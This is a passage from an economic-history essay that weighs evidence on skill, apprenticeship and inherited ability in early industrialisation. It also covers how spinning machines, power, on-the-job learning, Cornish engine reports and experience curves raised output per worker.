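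An essay on the Progress Forum, *the last crusade fighting for the holy land of industrialism*, is sympathetic to the skills explanation but doubts that fees are a valid instrument, because low fees reflect a large number of masters, and whatever made textiles grow might also have attracted masters. The historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson, for instance, think that Atlantic trade created the demand for both textiles and masters. The essay also points out that correcting for mills attracting mechanics should have made the elasticity smaller, not larger.

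The version in the Journal of Political Economy (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) reaches the same main conclusion about low wages and mechanical skill. The association is strong, and the fees make it likely that some of the skill came first, though how much is still uncertain.

### Encyclopédie subscribers in France

France allows a better comparison between ordinary schooling and upper-tail human capital. In *Human Capital and Industrialization*, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014) used a publisher's list of subscribers to the best-selling edition of the *Encyclopédie* to estimate how many people in each city followed science and technology, based on subscribers per head. Of the 193 cities they studied, 85 had subscribers, with 7,081 subscriptions in total. They measured ordinary schooling by the share of men who could sign their marriage certificates. Places with many literate men did not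 have more subscribers than others, so the effects of schooling and upper-tail human capital can be separated.

Between 1750 and 1850, cities with subscribers grew by 0.51 log points on average, or about 67 per cent, while the others grew by 0.26, or about 30 per cent. The gap hardly changes when cities are compared with others of similar size. Growth was also higher in cities with more subscribers per head, by about 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase, after allowing for ports, universities, early printing and other differences.

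The best evidence is the timing of city growth. In 1700–1750, before French industry took off, cities that would later have many subscribers grew little or no faster than the rest. After 1750 they grew faster, both before and after the Revolution. Literacy was associated with higher incomes but did not predict which cities would grow.

Wealth might explain the link between subscribers and growth. The *Encyclopédie* was expensive, and its buyers included nobles and officials who could invest in a mill whether or not they had read about one. However, Squicciarini and Voigtländer found that total book sales did not predict growth, and that the presence of noble families was associated with growth only where there were also many subscribers. They also used a survey of about 14,000 French firms from 1839–47, with wages as the measure of productivity because they had no better one. Firms in the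 industries with the most patented inventions were more productive in areas with many subscribers, while firms in older industries were not. These checks make it less likely that wealth was the whole explanation, but subscribers also differed from their neighbours in many unrecorded ways.

Squicciarini and Voigtländer treat the book as a marker of an educated elite that had long been present in the same places, as had earlier scientific societies. They do not claim that the book itself caused growth. They note that the elite also needed craftsmen, and that more than 10,000 English artisans worked in France in the early nineteenth century. No regional data on French apprenticeships exist, so they assume that skilled mechanics were in the same cities as readers. Their study therefore can't distinguish a supply of well-informed owners from a supply of people who could mend the machines.

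### Allen's argument from wages and coal

Early industry was associated with low wages, which fits poorly with Robert Allen's view that high wages and cheap coal made machines profitable in Britain first. Allen attributes the high wages to trade and the growth of London. The Roots of Progress notes that he also gives some weight to the cost of capital.

A made-up example shows how high wages could determine whether a machine was worth using. Suppose a machine costs £20 a year to own and run and replaces 400 days of work. If a day's work costs 15 pence, as it might in England, the machine saves £25 in wages (at 240 pence to the pound), which is more than it costs. If a day's work costs 10 pence, as it might in France, the machine saves less than £17, and its owner would lose money by using it. Allen, following the economist Paul David, adds that people improve the methods they actually use,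 so British firms kept improving their machines until these were efficient enough to save money even where wages were low.

Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2014), in *Precocious Albion*, accept that British workers earned more than French ones but say this was because they produced more. British workers were stronger because they ate better, and apprenticeship had trained them better. If the Frenchman in the example does two thirds as much in a day, the machine replaces 600 days of French work rather than 400. At 10 pence a day, that saves £25, the same as in England, and the reason to mechanise first in England disappears. Arthur Young, who had travelled in France, made the same point in 1790: labour "is generally in reality the cheapest where it is nominally the dearest".

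In an early draft, Kelly and colleagues turn this into a model. A country catches up with the best available techniques faster if its artisans are more capable. Their capability depends on how much their parents could spend on feeding and training them, which depends on income, and better techniques raise income. England starts slightly ahead, partly because its Poor Law taxed landowners to support the poor. As science advances, England crosses a threshold first and grows quickly, while France stays poor until science has advanced far enough for it to cross too. The model therefore produces the pattern Allen also wanted to explain, in which a high-wage country goes first and others follow, but without high wages causing invention. It shows that the argument is consistent but is not evidence that events happened this way.

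Kelly and colleagues also object that marine chronometers, gas lighting and chlorine bleaching were new or much better products that are hard to see as ways of saving labour. They add that steam often replaced water wheels or horses rather than people, and that Witney in Oxfordshire had low wages and no coal nearby but, according to Young, had adopted spinning jennies by 1807.

Historians also dispute the wage figures. In *Unreal Wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2016) object that the usual series estimate yearly income from daily pay without good evidence of how many days people worked. Jane Humphries also argues that inventors designed factories to use the cheap labour of women and children. In *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution*, Allen replies to her that the evidence still supports a high-wage economy.

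The county study is weaker evidence against Allen's claim than it first seems. As the Progress Forum essay notes, Allen compares Britain with other countries, so a comparison within England can't test his claim. Wages in Lancashire could have been low by English standards and still high by French ones. Coal may also have been cheap enough throughout England that a textile mill gained little from being closer to it.

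The price of skilled labour is better evidence of how England and France differed. According to Kelly and colleagues, unskilled workers cost about the same in both countries relative to their output, while highly skilled workers were considerably cheaper in England. That suggests England had more highly skilled workers, and it explains why they kept moving to France. The prices Allen cites probably affected which machines people developed, but they do not explain why England had so many people able to build them.

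### What diet, height and counting reveal

*Precocious Albion* is consistent with better-fed workers being stronger, cleverer or both. Severe hunger and repeated illness in childhood can stunt growth and impair mental development, so adults in a country that fed its children better may well have reasoned and learned better. But well-fed people can also do physical work for longer, so higher output is not enough to tell which effect was responsible.

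Historians usually use height to measure childhood nutrition, because armies recorded it, but it is a poor measure of mental ability. In modern populations taller people score slightly higher on intelligence tests, with a correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Even a correlation of 0.2 means that height accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in scores. Historians cannot convert a height difference of a few centimetres between English and French workers into a difference in test scores, especially as genes also affect height.

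Average heights also depend on who was measured. France drafted men by lottery in the 1820s, so its records from then cover ordinary young men. The earlier records cover volunteers, and men with better prospects may have stayed out of the army. Squicciarini and Voigtländer found that conscripts of 1819–26 were about 0.3 cm taller where *Encyclopédie* subscribers were one standard deviation more common. They reasonably read this as a sign of higher income, since people in growing regions could afford more food. For the same reason, tall workers in an industrial district may be a result of its success.

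Age-heaping is a more direct measure of mental skill. People who don't know their exact age tend to give a round number, so a census records too many people aged 30, 35 and 40. If 1,000 adults all know their ages, about 200 of the ages they state will end in 0 or 5. If 280 do, then about 100 people were rounding, because a fifth of the other 900, or 180, would have such ages anyway. Brian A'Hearn, Jörg Baten and Dorothee Crayen helped to establish age-heaping as a measure of numeracy in periods with no school tests.

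Whether people know their age depends on schooling, parish records and how often officials ask for it, as well as on being comfortable with numbers. An able person in a village without records may not know theirs. The measure also stops being informative once nearly everyone gets their age right, and it is almost useless as evidence about the upper tail because it does not show how many people could calculate the number of teeth a gear needs.

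### The claim that inherited ability rose before 1800

A few economists have proposed that people changed more deeply, through natural selection. Oded Galor and Omer Moav published a theoretical model of this in 2002, *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth*. In it, some families prefer to have fewer children and invest more in each, a preference that is distinct from intelligence. While most people are poor, these families earn more, and more of their children survive, so the preference spreads. Education and technology then reinforce each other until growth takes off.

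Gregory Clark brought historical data to the idea in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). He and Gillian Hamilton had studied English wills from 1585 to 1638 and found that the richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. The economy was not creating enough good positions for all these children, so many moved down the social scale. Clark argues that they brought with them habits such as patience and hard work, learned from their parents and perhaps inherited genetically.

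A standard formula from genetics shows how much this could have done:

change per generation = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the gap between the average IQ of parents, counting each parent once per surviving child, and the average of their whole generation. If it was 1 point, and half of that was heritable, average IQ would rise by half a point per generation, or 5 points over ten generations (about 300 years). That would noticeably increase the number of very able people, so selection isn't obviously too slow. But if the differential was only a fifth of a point, the rise would be 1 point. The wills record property and children, and nobody knows how closely property followed ability in 1600.

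The main problem with Clark's evidence is that a rich man's children also inherited land, contacts and money for apprenticeship fees, so their success doesn't show that they inherited his talents. The poorest men are also mostly missing from the evidence, because they rarely left wills. Clark thinks the rich had more surviving children as far back as 1250, so something else is needed to explain why growth accelerated after 1750. Clark and Neil Cummins later found that this advantage disappeared among couples who married after about 1780, just as industry was taking off.

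Ancient DNA has given the idea some new support. In 2024 Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues released a preprint, not yet peer reviewed, that used DNA from more than 8,000 people who lived in Europe and western Asia over the past 14,000 years. Gene variants associated today with higher test scores and more schooling had become more common, in a statistical pattern that suggested selection. But the researchers cautioned that these traits had been measured in modern industrial societies and that it was unclear what had been useful in the past. Variants linked to schooling can also reflect family background. A change across such a wide region over thousands of years can't explain why Britain industrialised before France, and it provides very little evidence about the period from 1600 to 1800.

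The county evidence limits what inheritance can explain. Northern counties that were in the bottom quarter for wages in the 1760s were in the top quarter by the 1830s, and two generations are far too few for selection to have caused that change. Able people could have moved north, but Kelly and colleagues found that most older skilled men in 1851 still lived in the county where they were born. A defender of selection could answer that ability had already risen all over England and that other causes decided where industry went. That may be true, but comparing counties would then provide no evidence for selection either.

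The evidence best supports training as the meaning of "smarter". In England, this was practical skill with metal and machinery among a small minority, passed on mostly by apprenticeship. The French results add some support for knowledge of science and technology among owners and officials. Average literacy predicted growth poorly in both countries, though the English test was weak. Britain enrolled only 11 per cent of children in primary school as late as 1855, while Scandinavia, where nearly everyone could read by 1800, fell behind. Better food may have raised ordinary workers' ability somewhat, but no one has separated that effect from those of strength and training. No one has tested whether people were born cleverer in 1800 than in 1600.

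## What machines did to output per worker, 1770–1900

The mechanics of Lancashire and the West Riding could build and repair spinning machines. Cotton is a good place to start measuring how much more a worker produced with these machines, because spinners sold yarn in standard weights and thicknesses, so historians can compare hand and machine work directly.

### The hours needed to spin cotton

The best-known figures, usually credited to the historian Stanley Chapman, are the hours of labour it took to turn 100 pounds of cotton into yarn. Munro (2012), in *The Industrial Revolution in Consumer Goods*, gives the hours below. The last column divides the hours in the row above by the hours in each row.

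| Method | Hours per 100 lb | Gain over the previous method |
|---|---|---|
| Indian hand spinners, 18th century | 50,000 or more | – |
| Crompton's mule, 1779 | 2,000 | 25 times |
| 100-spindle mule, 1798 | 1,000 | 2 times |
| Water-powered mule, 1800 | 300 | 3.3 times |
| Roberts's automatic mule, 1825 | 135 | 2.2 times |
| Machines of 1972 | 40 | 3.4 times |

Between hand spinning and 1825 the gain comes to about 370 times, and Crompton's original invention accounts for most of it.

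The first figure, 50,000 hours, is misleading, however. *After the great inventions* (Maw, Solar and colleagues, 2022) traces it to Harold Catling's history of the mule, where it was an estimate of the time needed to spin very fine yarn, known as 80s. The number is the yarn's count, meaning the number of 840-yard hanks in a pound, so a pound of 80s is about 38 miles long. Nobody in Britain spun such yarn before the mule, so Catling had to use the working speeds of Indian spinners. British hand spinners mostly made yarn of about 16s, which has a fifth of the length per pound.

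Maw and colleagues estimate that a British woman at a spinning wheel made about eight hanks of coarse yarn a day. A hundred pounds of 16s yarn contains 1,600 hanks, which would take her 200 days, or 2,400 hours at twelve hours a day. This is about a twentieth of the figure in the table. Robert Allen's estimate of a hand spinner's daily output implies 1,200 hours, and a lower estimate of output by Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider implies about 2,900.

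The first machines therefore saved much less labour on ordinary yarn than the table suggests. They also produced less per spindle than the wheel, at most two hanks a day, because threads kept breaking and the operator had to stop to mend them. A jenny with 16 spindles made about 26 hanks a day, just over three times as much as a wheel. Workers on the first mules produced about five times as much as hand spinners, and workers on the first water frames over six times as much. Both machines also made finer yarn.

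Maw and colleagues collected 1,465 newspaper advertisements for spinning machinery from 1780 to 1835, which show that the machines grew steadily larger. Between the 1790s and the early 1830s, the number of spindles on the average mule rose by 76 per cent, the number of mules per worker by 39 per cent, and the yarn produced per spindle by 140 per cent. Together, these changes raised output per worker almost sixfold. Including improvements made before the 1790s, output per worker had risen about twentyfold since Crompton's first mule.

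The invention of the mule raised output per worker about fivefold, and half a century of improvements raised it another twentyfold, for a total of about a hundredfold. On a logarithmic scale, the improvements account for roughly two thirds of the gain. The advertisements contain little information about who made these improvements or how, so we can't tell from them how much came from trial and error.

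These figures cover only spinning. Maw and colleagues include the workers who cleaned and straightened the fibres beforehand, and estimate yearly output per worker at 94 pounds of yarn by hand, 187 with an early jenny, 894 in 1817 and 2,919 in 1850. Output rose 31-fold by weight, which probably understates the gain because yarn became finer over the period.

### Why the national gain was so much smaller

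While spinning was being transformed, British output per head grew by less than 1 per cent a year. Suppose spinning uses 5 per cent of a country's labour and a machine makes spinners a hundred times as productive. The country can produce the same goods with about 95 per cent of its former labour, so output per worker rises by about 5 per cent. Even a machine that spun instantly would raise output per worker by only 5.3 per cent. Munro thinks the whole cotton industry directly contributed no more than 5 to 8 per cent of industrial employment and national output.

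The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the price of a piece of cloth. Munro reproduces inflation-adjusted figures by the economic historian Knick Harley that divide the price of printing cloth into its parts.

| Shillings per piece | 1786–90 | 1826–30 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cotton | 10.3 | 2.8 | 73% |
| Spinning | 23.3 | 2.5 | 89% |
| Weaving | 6.8 | 4.5 | 34% |
| Finished cloth | 40.4 | 9.8 | 76% |

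In the late 1780s spinning made up 58 per cent of the price of cloth, so cheaper spinning lowered the price considerably. By the late 1820s it made up only a quarter and weaving had become the largest cost, so further progress in spinning could do little to lower the price. The fall in the price of raw cotton was only partly due to machinery. Eli Whitney's cotton gin removed the seeds quickly, but planters in the American South also greatly expanded the use of slave labour to grow the crop.

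Cotton manufacturers found new customers abroad, so their industry did not shrink as a share of the economy, as industries often do when their products become much cheaper. Cotton goods rose from 12 per cent of British exports in the late 1790s to 48 per cent in the late 1820s. The industry therefore contributed much more to growth than its original size would suggest. Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, cites two estimates of the contribution from textiles. Gregory Clark attributes over half of England's productivity gain between 1760 and 1860 to textiles, and Harley attributes 36 per cent of the British gain between 1780 and 1860 to them. The total gain was rather small, however.

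Steam produced much less of it. To estimate the contribution of a single technology, Nicholas Crafts used a version of growth accounting, which can be written as:

contribution of steam = (steam capital's share of income × growth of steam capital per worker) + (steam power's share of output × growth in its efficiency)

If, hypothetically, the owners of steam engines receive 0.5 per cent of national income and steam capital per worker grows by 5 per cent a year, the first term adds only 0.025 percentage points to annual growth. A new technology can spread quickly for decades before its share of income is large enough to add much to growth, which is why Crafts dates steam's productivity gains to after 1830. *Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022) describes growth-accounting studies, including Crafts's, as generally finding a fairly modest role for powered machinery.

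This doesn't conflict with the large gains in cotton, because the early machines hardly used steam. People worked the jennies and first mules by hand, and horses or water drove the early factories. Munro dates the move from water to steam in mule spinning to the 1820s and 1830s. But Crafts's method may understate steam's contribution, because it excludes improvements that steam engines led to elsewhere, such as the better tools that engine builders later used to make threshing machines.

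### Hand and machine methods in 1890s America

In 1894 the United States Congress asked the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to find out how much machinery had increased what a worker could produce. His staff visited workshops and factories and published nearly 1,600 pages of results in 1899 as *Hand and Machine Labor*. For more than 620 manufactured goods, they listed every operation in making the item by hand and by the most modern machine methods, and how long each operation took. Where they could no longer find anyone using the hand method, they searched old business records.

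One of the goods was a steel garden rake with 14 teeth. A factory made a batch of 300 in 16 operations, and the staff scaled the times to a dozen rakes. Cutting the iron with water-powered shears took 2 minutes and 24 seconds, and inspecting the rakes and overseeing the work took 24 minutes. The staff then matched each factory operation, where possible, to the hand operation that did the same job.

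Wright never managed to add all this up. Atack and colleagues did so more than a century later, using 4,405 matched operations and leaving out goods whose hand method used any steam or water power. On average, the machine method took 17.2 per cent of the labour time that the hand method did, making labour almost six times as productive, even though only 55 per cent of the factory operations used steam or water power.

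To isolate the effect of power, Atack and colleagues compared powered and unpowered operations in making the same good. If cutting a rake's iron, a powered operation, sped up much more than inspecting it, an unpowered one, they attributed the difference to power. Power cut the time for an operation by about 65 per cent beyond the savings in unpowered work. Since only about half the operations used power, it accounts for 32.5 per cent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their estimates imply that even without power, the average operation would have been about 3.3 times as fast as by hand.

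Factory owners would naturally mechanise the operations where they expected to save the most time, which would exaggerate the effect of power. To correct for this, Atack and colleagues gave a specialist in the history of technology a list of the words used for the operations, but not the study's data. The specialist marked those that a machine could have done by 1900, such as "cutting" and "sewing", and those that a machine mostly could not, such as "overseeing" and "finishing". Using only the differences in mechanisation predicted by the specialist's markings, they estimated power's share at 23.5 per cent. The margin of error includes the original estimate, so between a quarter and a third is a reasonable estimate.

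Atack and colleagues then looked for other explanations, using a slightly smaller sample in which power accounted for 34.6 per cent of the gain. Dividing the work among more specialised workers accounted for 16.3 per cent, producing in large batches for 2.4 per cent and shorter working days for 2.6 per cent. Another 9.5 per cent was associated with the age of the hand-labour records, which were 27 years older on average. With a small allowance for quality, the factors other than power add up to 31.3 per cent, leaving about 34 per cent unexplained. But the age of a record doesn't explain why work became faster, so closer to 44 per cent of the gain has no identified cause.

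These shares are less certain than the estimate for power, because Atack and colleagues had no comparable way to separate causation from correlation. Some of the unexplained gain may also have come from better tools and machines worked by hand or foot, which count as unpowered. If workers were brought together in a factory because of a steam engine, the division of labour there was partly due to the engine, even in operations that used no power.

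The sixfold gain is also too high for manufacturing as a whole. Wright's staff chose the most modern factories, and the goods were not representative. The matched operations leave out 3,275 new tasks that the factories created, such as supplying power and inspecting work that had passed through many hands. These took more labour than the factories saved by dropping old tasks. Even so, no other study of the period measures the effect of powered machinery so directly. Wright's evidence supports giving machines a major role, probably larger than that of any other single factor, but crediting them with well under half of the gain.

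### How weavers came to mind more looms

In 1902 an American cotton weaver produced over 25 times as much cloth an hour as a weaver had a century earlier. The earlier weaver used one handloom, while the later one tended seven or eight power looms. James Bessen studied the industry in enough detail to estimate how much of the gain came from having more looms, how much from better looms and how much from the weavers.

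He worked out how weavers spent their time. A power loom threw a shuttle back and forth, laying a thread with each pass, and had to stop whenever the thread ran out or broke. At 130 passes a minute, the thread ran out about every seven minutes, and changing the shuttle took about 12 seconds. A loom that could weave four yards an hour would produce only three if it ran three quarters of the time. New weavers might keep a loom running just a fifth of the time, because they were slow to notice faults and caused some themselves.

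In Bessen's model, a weaver spends time on each yard of cloth repairing or reloading stopped looms, doing small jobs while the looms run, and watching. An invention can make a task quicker or less frequent, or speed up the loom. The weft fork, for instance, stopped the loom as soon as the thread broke, so the weaver did not have to wind it back. Bessen estimated the savings from each major invention using old manuals, trade publications and timings on working looms in museums.

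Bessen calculated that the century's inventions together raised the efficiency of looms about 3.8 times and that of weavers about 4.6 times. Since these increases were similar, the inventions alone could not explain why each weaver tended seven times as many looms by the end of the century. He looked for the rest of the explanation in the payroll records of the Lawrence Company, a textile firm in Lowell, Massachusetts.

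The number of looms in one room of its mill stayed at 144 from 1835 to 1855. Looms per weaver rose from 1.8 to 3.4, while output per loom hardly changed, so output per weaver grew by 2.9 per cent a year. Bessen found that higher wages, which gave the company some reason to use more looms and fewer weavers, explained at most 0.1 percentage points of this growth, and small improvements to the equipment explained at most 0.3. He attributes most of the remaining 2.5 points to skills that weavers learned on the job.

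The best evidence comes from 1842, when the mills moved weavers from two looms to three. Managers slowed the looms by about 15 per cent because the weavers could not keep up. About a year and a half later, weavers were running three looms each at the old speed. Some historians have argued that the owners simply made weavers work harder. Bessen replies that weavers, who were paid by the piece, had the most reason to work hard in the summer of 1842, before the company cut the rate. But their output did not clearly rise until early 1844, after they had time to learn.

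The published version, *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (Bessen 2012), calls the cause "improved labor quality" and explains that better workers spent less time monitoring the looms. The earlier draft shows that this mainly means learned skill rather than greater cleverness. New weavers improved over six months or more, and they took longer to learn when they had three or four looms. An experienced weaver could anticipate a fault, repair it quickly and plan her movements between looms. These skills did not require much schooling. By the 1850s many of the weavers were Irish immigrants, often unable to write, and controlling for whether a weaver could sign her name made little difference to Bessen's results.

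This learning also cost the company money, because it lost cloth while weavers got used to the extra loom. By 1842 the lost cloth cost less relative to wages, and weavers were staying longer in their jobs, which gave the company more time to benefit from their learning. These changes help explain why the company waited until then to assign a third loom, although the looms themselves had changed little.

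Bessen estimates the effect of skill partly by ruling out other causes, so his figure could include some extra effort or better management. The average productivity of new weavers could also have risen because the slowest ones left. He also chose two decades with few important inventions. Over the whole century, output per weaver grew by about 3.2 per cent a year, of which he attributes about 1 point to learning and 2.1 to inventions and other changes. Learning's share of about a third over the century is a better guide to the long run than its much higher share at Lowell.

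Workers elsewhere also got very different results from similar machines. *The Cotton Trade in England*, by the late nineteenth-century German economist Schulze-Gaevernitz, compares mills using automatic mules. A mill in Oldham, near Manchester, employed 2.4 workers per 1,000 spindles, while one in Mulhouse, in Alsace, employed 5.8. Differences in the yarn or the size of the machines may explain some of the gap. Clark found similar differences between countries in looms per weaver around 1910, and thinks workers in the more productive countries worked harder. Bessen thinks they had learned more, though his evidence comes from Lowell and does not settle the question for India or Japan.

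### Whether machines reduced the need for skill

Many people at the time thought machines made skill less necessary. Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who admired the factory system, argued in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835) that improvements in machinery tended to replace trained craftsmen with ordinary labourers, women and children. He hoped the automatic mule would free mill owners from relying on skilled spinners, who were well paid and often went on strike.

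Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed early mechanical computers, had given a different reason in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). He pointed out that a craftsman who makes a whole article must be skilled enough for its hardest part, and his employer pays for that skill even during the easy parts. Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which only two need a craftsman at 12 pence an hour. The labour costs 120 pence if the craftsman does the whole job, but 56 pence if a labourer at 4 pence an hour does the other eight hours.

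In this example the employer saves more than half the wage bill, but the job still takes ten hours. Deskilling can therefore make goods cheaper without raising output per hour. Wright's study measured hours, so the sixfold gain does not include such savings.

The same study, *De-skilling* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2023), provides a test of Ure's claim. It found that steam and water power reduced the skill needed in American manufacturing, but accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the deskilling that took place as factories replaced craft workshops. Ure was right about the direction of the effect but seems to have greatly exaggerated the role of powered machines. Much of the remaining deskilling may have come from dividing up the work, as Babbage's argument would suggest, though the small effect of power does not prove this.

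"Unskilled" is a poor description of the people who ran the machines, as the weavers at Lowell show. A factory worker usually had much less to learn than a craftsman who made the whole product, and could learn it in months rather than through a long apprenticeship. But the difference between a new weaver and an experienced one was large enough that the mills accepted lower output while people learned.

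In spinning, mechanisation created a new group of skilled workers. Hand spinning had been poorly paid work, done mostly by women. The mule turned spinning into a job for men, and Munro places these mule spinners among the best-paid skilled workers in industry. The automatic mule did not eliminate them, although Ure had hoped it would. At the end of the century, Schulze-Gaevernitz found that each spinner in Lancashire was still in charge of a pair of mules, which were longer and carried more spindles than those of Ure's day.

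## Improvement through repetition and shared experience, 1810–1970s

Spinning mules grew longer and faster for half a century, but hardly anyone wrote down who made the changes or how they came up with them. The steam engines that pumped water out of Cornish mines also improved gradually, but there are performance figures for them from 1811 to 1904, which engineers used to decide what to build next.

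### Cornish pumping engines

Cornwall, in the far south-west of England, had copper and tin but no coal. Mine owners had to ship coal from Wales, so they cared a great deal about how much pumping an engine could do with it. Engineers measured this as "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine raised by one foot for each bushel of coal it burned. (Sources disagree on whether the bushel weighed 84 or 94 pounds.)

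*Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) gives the early figures. John Smeaton varied the parts of a model Newcomen engine one at a time, as he had with his water wheels, and reached a duty of 9.45 million in 1772. Watt's engines started at 18 million and later reached 26 million. A bushel of good coal contains enough energy for a duty of roughly a billion, so Watt's pumping engines still wasted about 97 per cent of the energy.

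Boulton and Watt put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801. Each year they charged mine owners a third of what they saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine, and the owners came to resent the charge. Watt's patent was also broad enough to block other people's improvements. Jonathan Hornblower developed a two-cylinder engine in 1781, but Boulton and Watt obstructed his attempts to perfect it. When the patent expired in 1800, the owners were content to stop paying and neglected their engines, so progress did not resume immediately.

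In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly report on the engines, later called *Lean's Engine Reporter* after its first compiler, Joel Lean. It listed each engine's duty, its main technical details and how its operators ran it. A counter in a locked box recorded the strokes, which made cheating harder. The managers wanted to find the best methods quickly and to make the engineers compete.

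At about the same time, Richard Trevithick built a pumping engine that used high-pressure steam "expansively". In an ordinary engine, steam flows into the cylinder throughout the piston's stroke. In an expansive engine, a valve shuts off the steam early, and the steam already inside expands and pushes the piston the rest of the way. If the valve closes a quarter of the way through the stroke, and the pressure then falls in inverse proportion to the steam's volume, the engine uses a quarter of the steam but does 0.25 × (1 + ln 4), or about 60 per cent, of the work. Each pound of steam therefore does about 2.4 times as much work. Watt knew of the method, but his steam was at such low pressure that it soon became too weak to push the piston.

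Trevithick did not patent this engine, and other engineers copied and altered it. They raised the pressure, closed the valve earlier, enlarged the boilers, reduced heat losses and improved the pumps. The engineer William Pole, whom Nuvolari quotes, wrote in 1844 that the changes had been so gradual that it was hard to say who had made them or when. By Pole's figures, the changes had since 1821 raised average duty from 28 million to over 50 million, and the duty of the best engines from 47 million to over 100 million.

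No accepted theory explained these gains. In 1838 G. H. Palmer calculated from the caloric theory, which treated heat as a kind of fluid, that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. Nuvolari reports in *Data for engineering design* that Palmer did not doubt the Cornish engineers' sincerity, but said their claims went beyond the limits set by nature. Within six years the average Cornish engine exceeded his limit. Thermodynamics, which does explain the gains, took shape only around 1850. An engineer who trusted the best available calculation would have stopped improving the engine too soon, as with Parent's theory of the water wheel.

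It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from publishing the figures. Duty began to climb soon after 1811, which fits the idea that the reports helped. But Trevithick's engine arrived at about the same time, and a promising new design might have improved quickly anyway. Copper mining was also expanding, so mines were ordering more engines, and each new engine was another trial. A comparison with Lancashire, where nobody published such reports, does not settle the matter. *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50* (Nuvolari and Verspagen, 2009) finds that Lancashire kept to Watt's low-pressure engine even though the Cornish fuel savings were widely discussed. Coal was much cheaper in Lancashire, so mill owners had less reason to copy the Cornish engines, however much they knew about them.

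The improvement slowed after about 1846. Nuvolari suggests diminishing returns as the cause, which would fit Mokyr's argument that tinkering stops producing gains without new knowledge of nature. But the copper industry also went into recession after the 1850s, and with fewer new engines there were fewer trials.

### Why rivals shared what they knew

Firms that compete usually keep such information to themselves. Robert Allen, who also proposed the explanation based on high wages and cheap coal, found an exception in the iron industry of the Cleveland district of north-east England between 1850 and 1875. In 1983 he named it "collective invention". Ironmakers there spent little on research, but they told one another about the design and performance of their blast furnaces, in conversation and at meetings of engineers. If a firm built a slightly taller furnace and it burned less fuel, the next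 firm to build one made it a little taller still. Over many small steps, the height of furnaces rose from about 50 feet to 80, and the temperature of the air blown into them rose from about 600 to 1,400 degrees Fahrenheit.

Sharing results gives everyone more trials to learn from. If ten mines each try five engine designs and publish the results, each can choose the best of fifty designs instead of the best of its own five, without anyone running an extra trial. In the bookkeeping formula, sharing also raises the next trial's chance of success, because the engineer starts from the best engine in the county rather than his own last one.

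Nuvolari explains this openness by how Cornish mining worked. Investors usually divided a mine into 64 shares, and many held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Mines hired engineers job by job, so a high figure in the *Reporter* was good advertising for an engineer. Nuvolari also points to the memory of Watt's patent. Cornwall accounted for 9.4 per cent of British steam patents up to 1812, more than any area except London. Its share fell to 0.9 per cent from 1813 to 1852, while its engineers were building the most efficient engines in the country.

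British patents were expensive before 1852, and many small changes would not have been worth the fee, so a low number of patents does not prove that engineers preferred to share. Arthur Woolf's experience is better evidence. In 1812 he returned to Cornwall with a patented two-cylinder engine and asked for a share of the fuel savings, as Boulton and Watt had done. Most mine owners waited until his patent expired in 1818. He did not patent the better steam valve he invented in 1823. In 1841 James Sims patented another two-cylinder engine. The first one in use ranked second in the *Reporter*, but other mines avoided the design.

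### The experience curve

The Cornish reports measured progress against the calendar. In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright measured it against production instead. In *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes*, he reported that the labour cost of an aeroplane fell by about 20 per cent every time the number built doubled. Economists call this regularity the experience curve, or the learning curve when they have only labour in mind. A common way to write it is:

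c(n) = c(1) × n^(−b)

Here c(1) is the cost of the first unit, c(n) is the cost of the nth, and b measures how fast cost falls. Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). For a 20 per cent fall, 2^(−b) must equal 0.8, so b is about 0.32.

If the first aeroplane costs 100, the second costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth about 51. After ten doublings, at the 1,024th aeroplane, the cost is 100 multiplied by 0.8 ten times, or about 11. Reducing it to about 1 takes ten more doublings, which means building over a million aeroplanes.

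A factory that makes 1,000 units a year therefore goes through almost ten doublings in its first year and only one in its second. On this formula, a product should improve very fast when it is new, and then more slowly unless output keeps growing. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, describes a similar pattern across many technologies, in which the first version is usually poor and rapid improvement often follows. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable took a day to carry a short message and failed within three weeks. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, then about every six months for more than fifteen years after the laser appeared in 1960.

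Korzekwa thinks early versions of a technology leave many easy improvements undone, and that people learn more once they can use the technology. Computer chips are an exception to this pattern of rapid early improvement, because they improved at a steady rate through several changes of technology. Korzekwa has not rigorously checked the patterns he describes, and gives even odds that at least one of them is mostly wrong.

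Wright's curve shows how cost fell but not why. Wright mentioned workers getting better with practice, but also fewer disruptive design changes, set-up time spread over more aeroplanes, and more tooling, which is partly mechanisation and let less skilled people do the work. A falling curve can therefore reflect several of the causes that need to be separated in this debate.

### What workers learn and what factories learn

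Practice alone can raise a worker's output only so far. Leunig (2003), in *Piece rates and learning*, used more than 14,000 weekly payroll records to study women who ran ring frames at the Lyman Mills in Massachusetts between 1903 and 1912. Ring frames were then replacing the mule in American spinning. The mill paid by the piece, so earnings tracked output. After adjusting for general changes in pay, Leunig found that a spinner's hourly earnings rose from about 9 cents to 12 over her first two years and then stopped rising.

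To test whether the average rose because slow workers left, Leunig grouped the spinners by how long they eventually stayed and followed each group only during the weeks before any of its members quit. Output still rose in every group. Spinners who stayed for years had not started out faster than those who soon left. But of 27 women who stayed at least two years, six showed little or no improvement.

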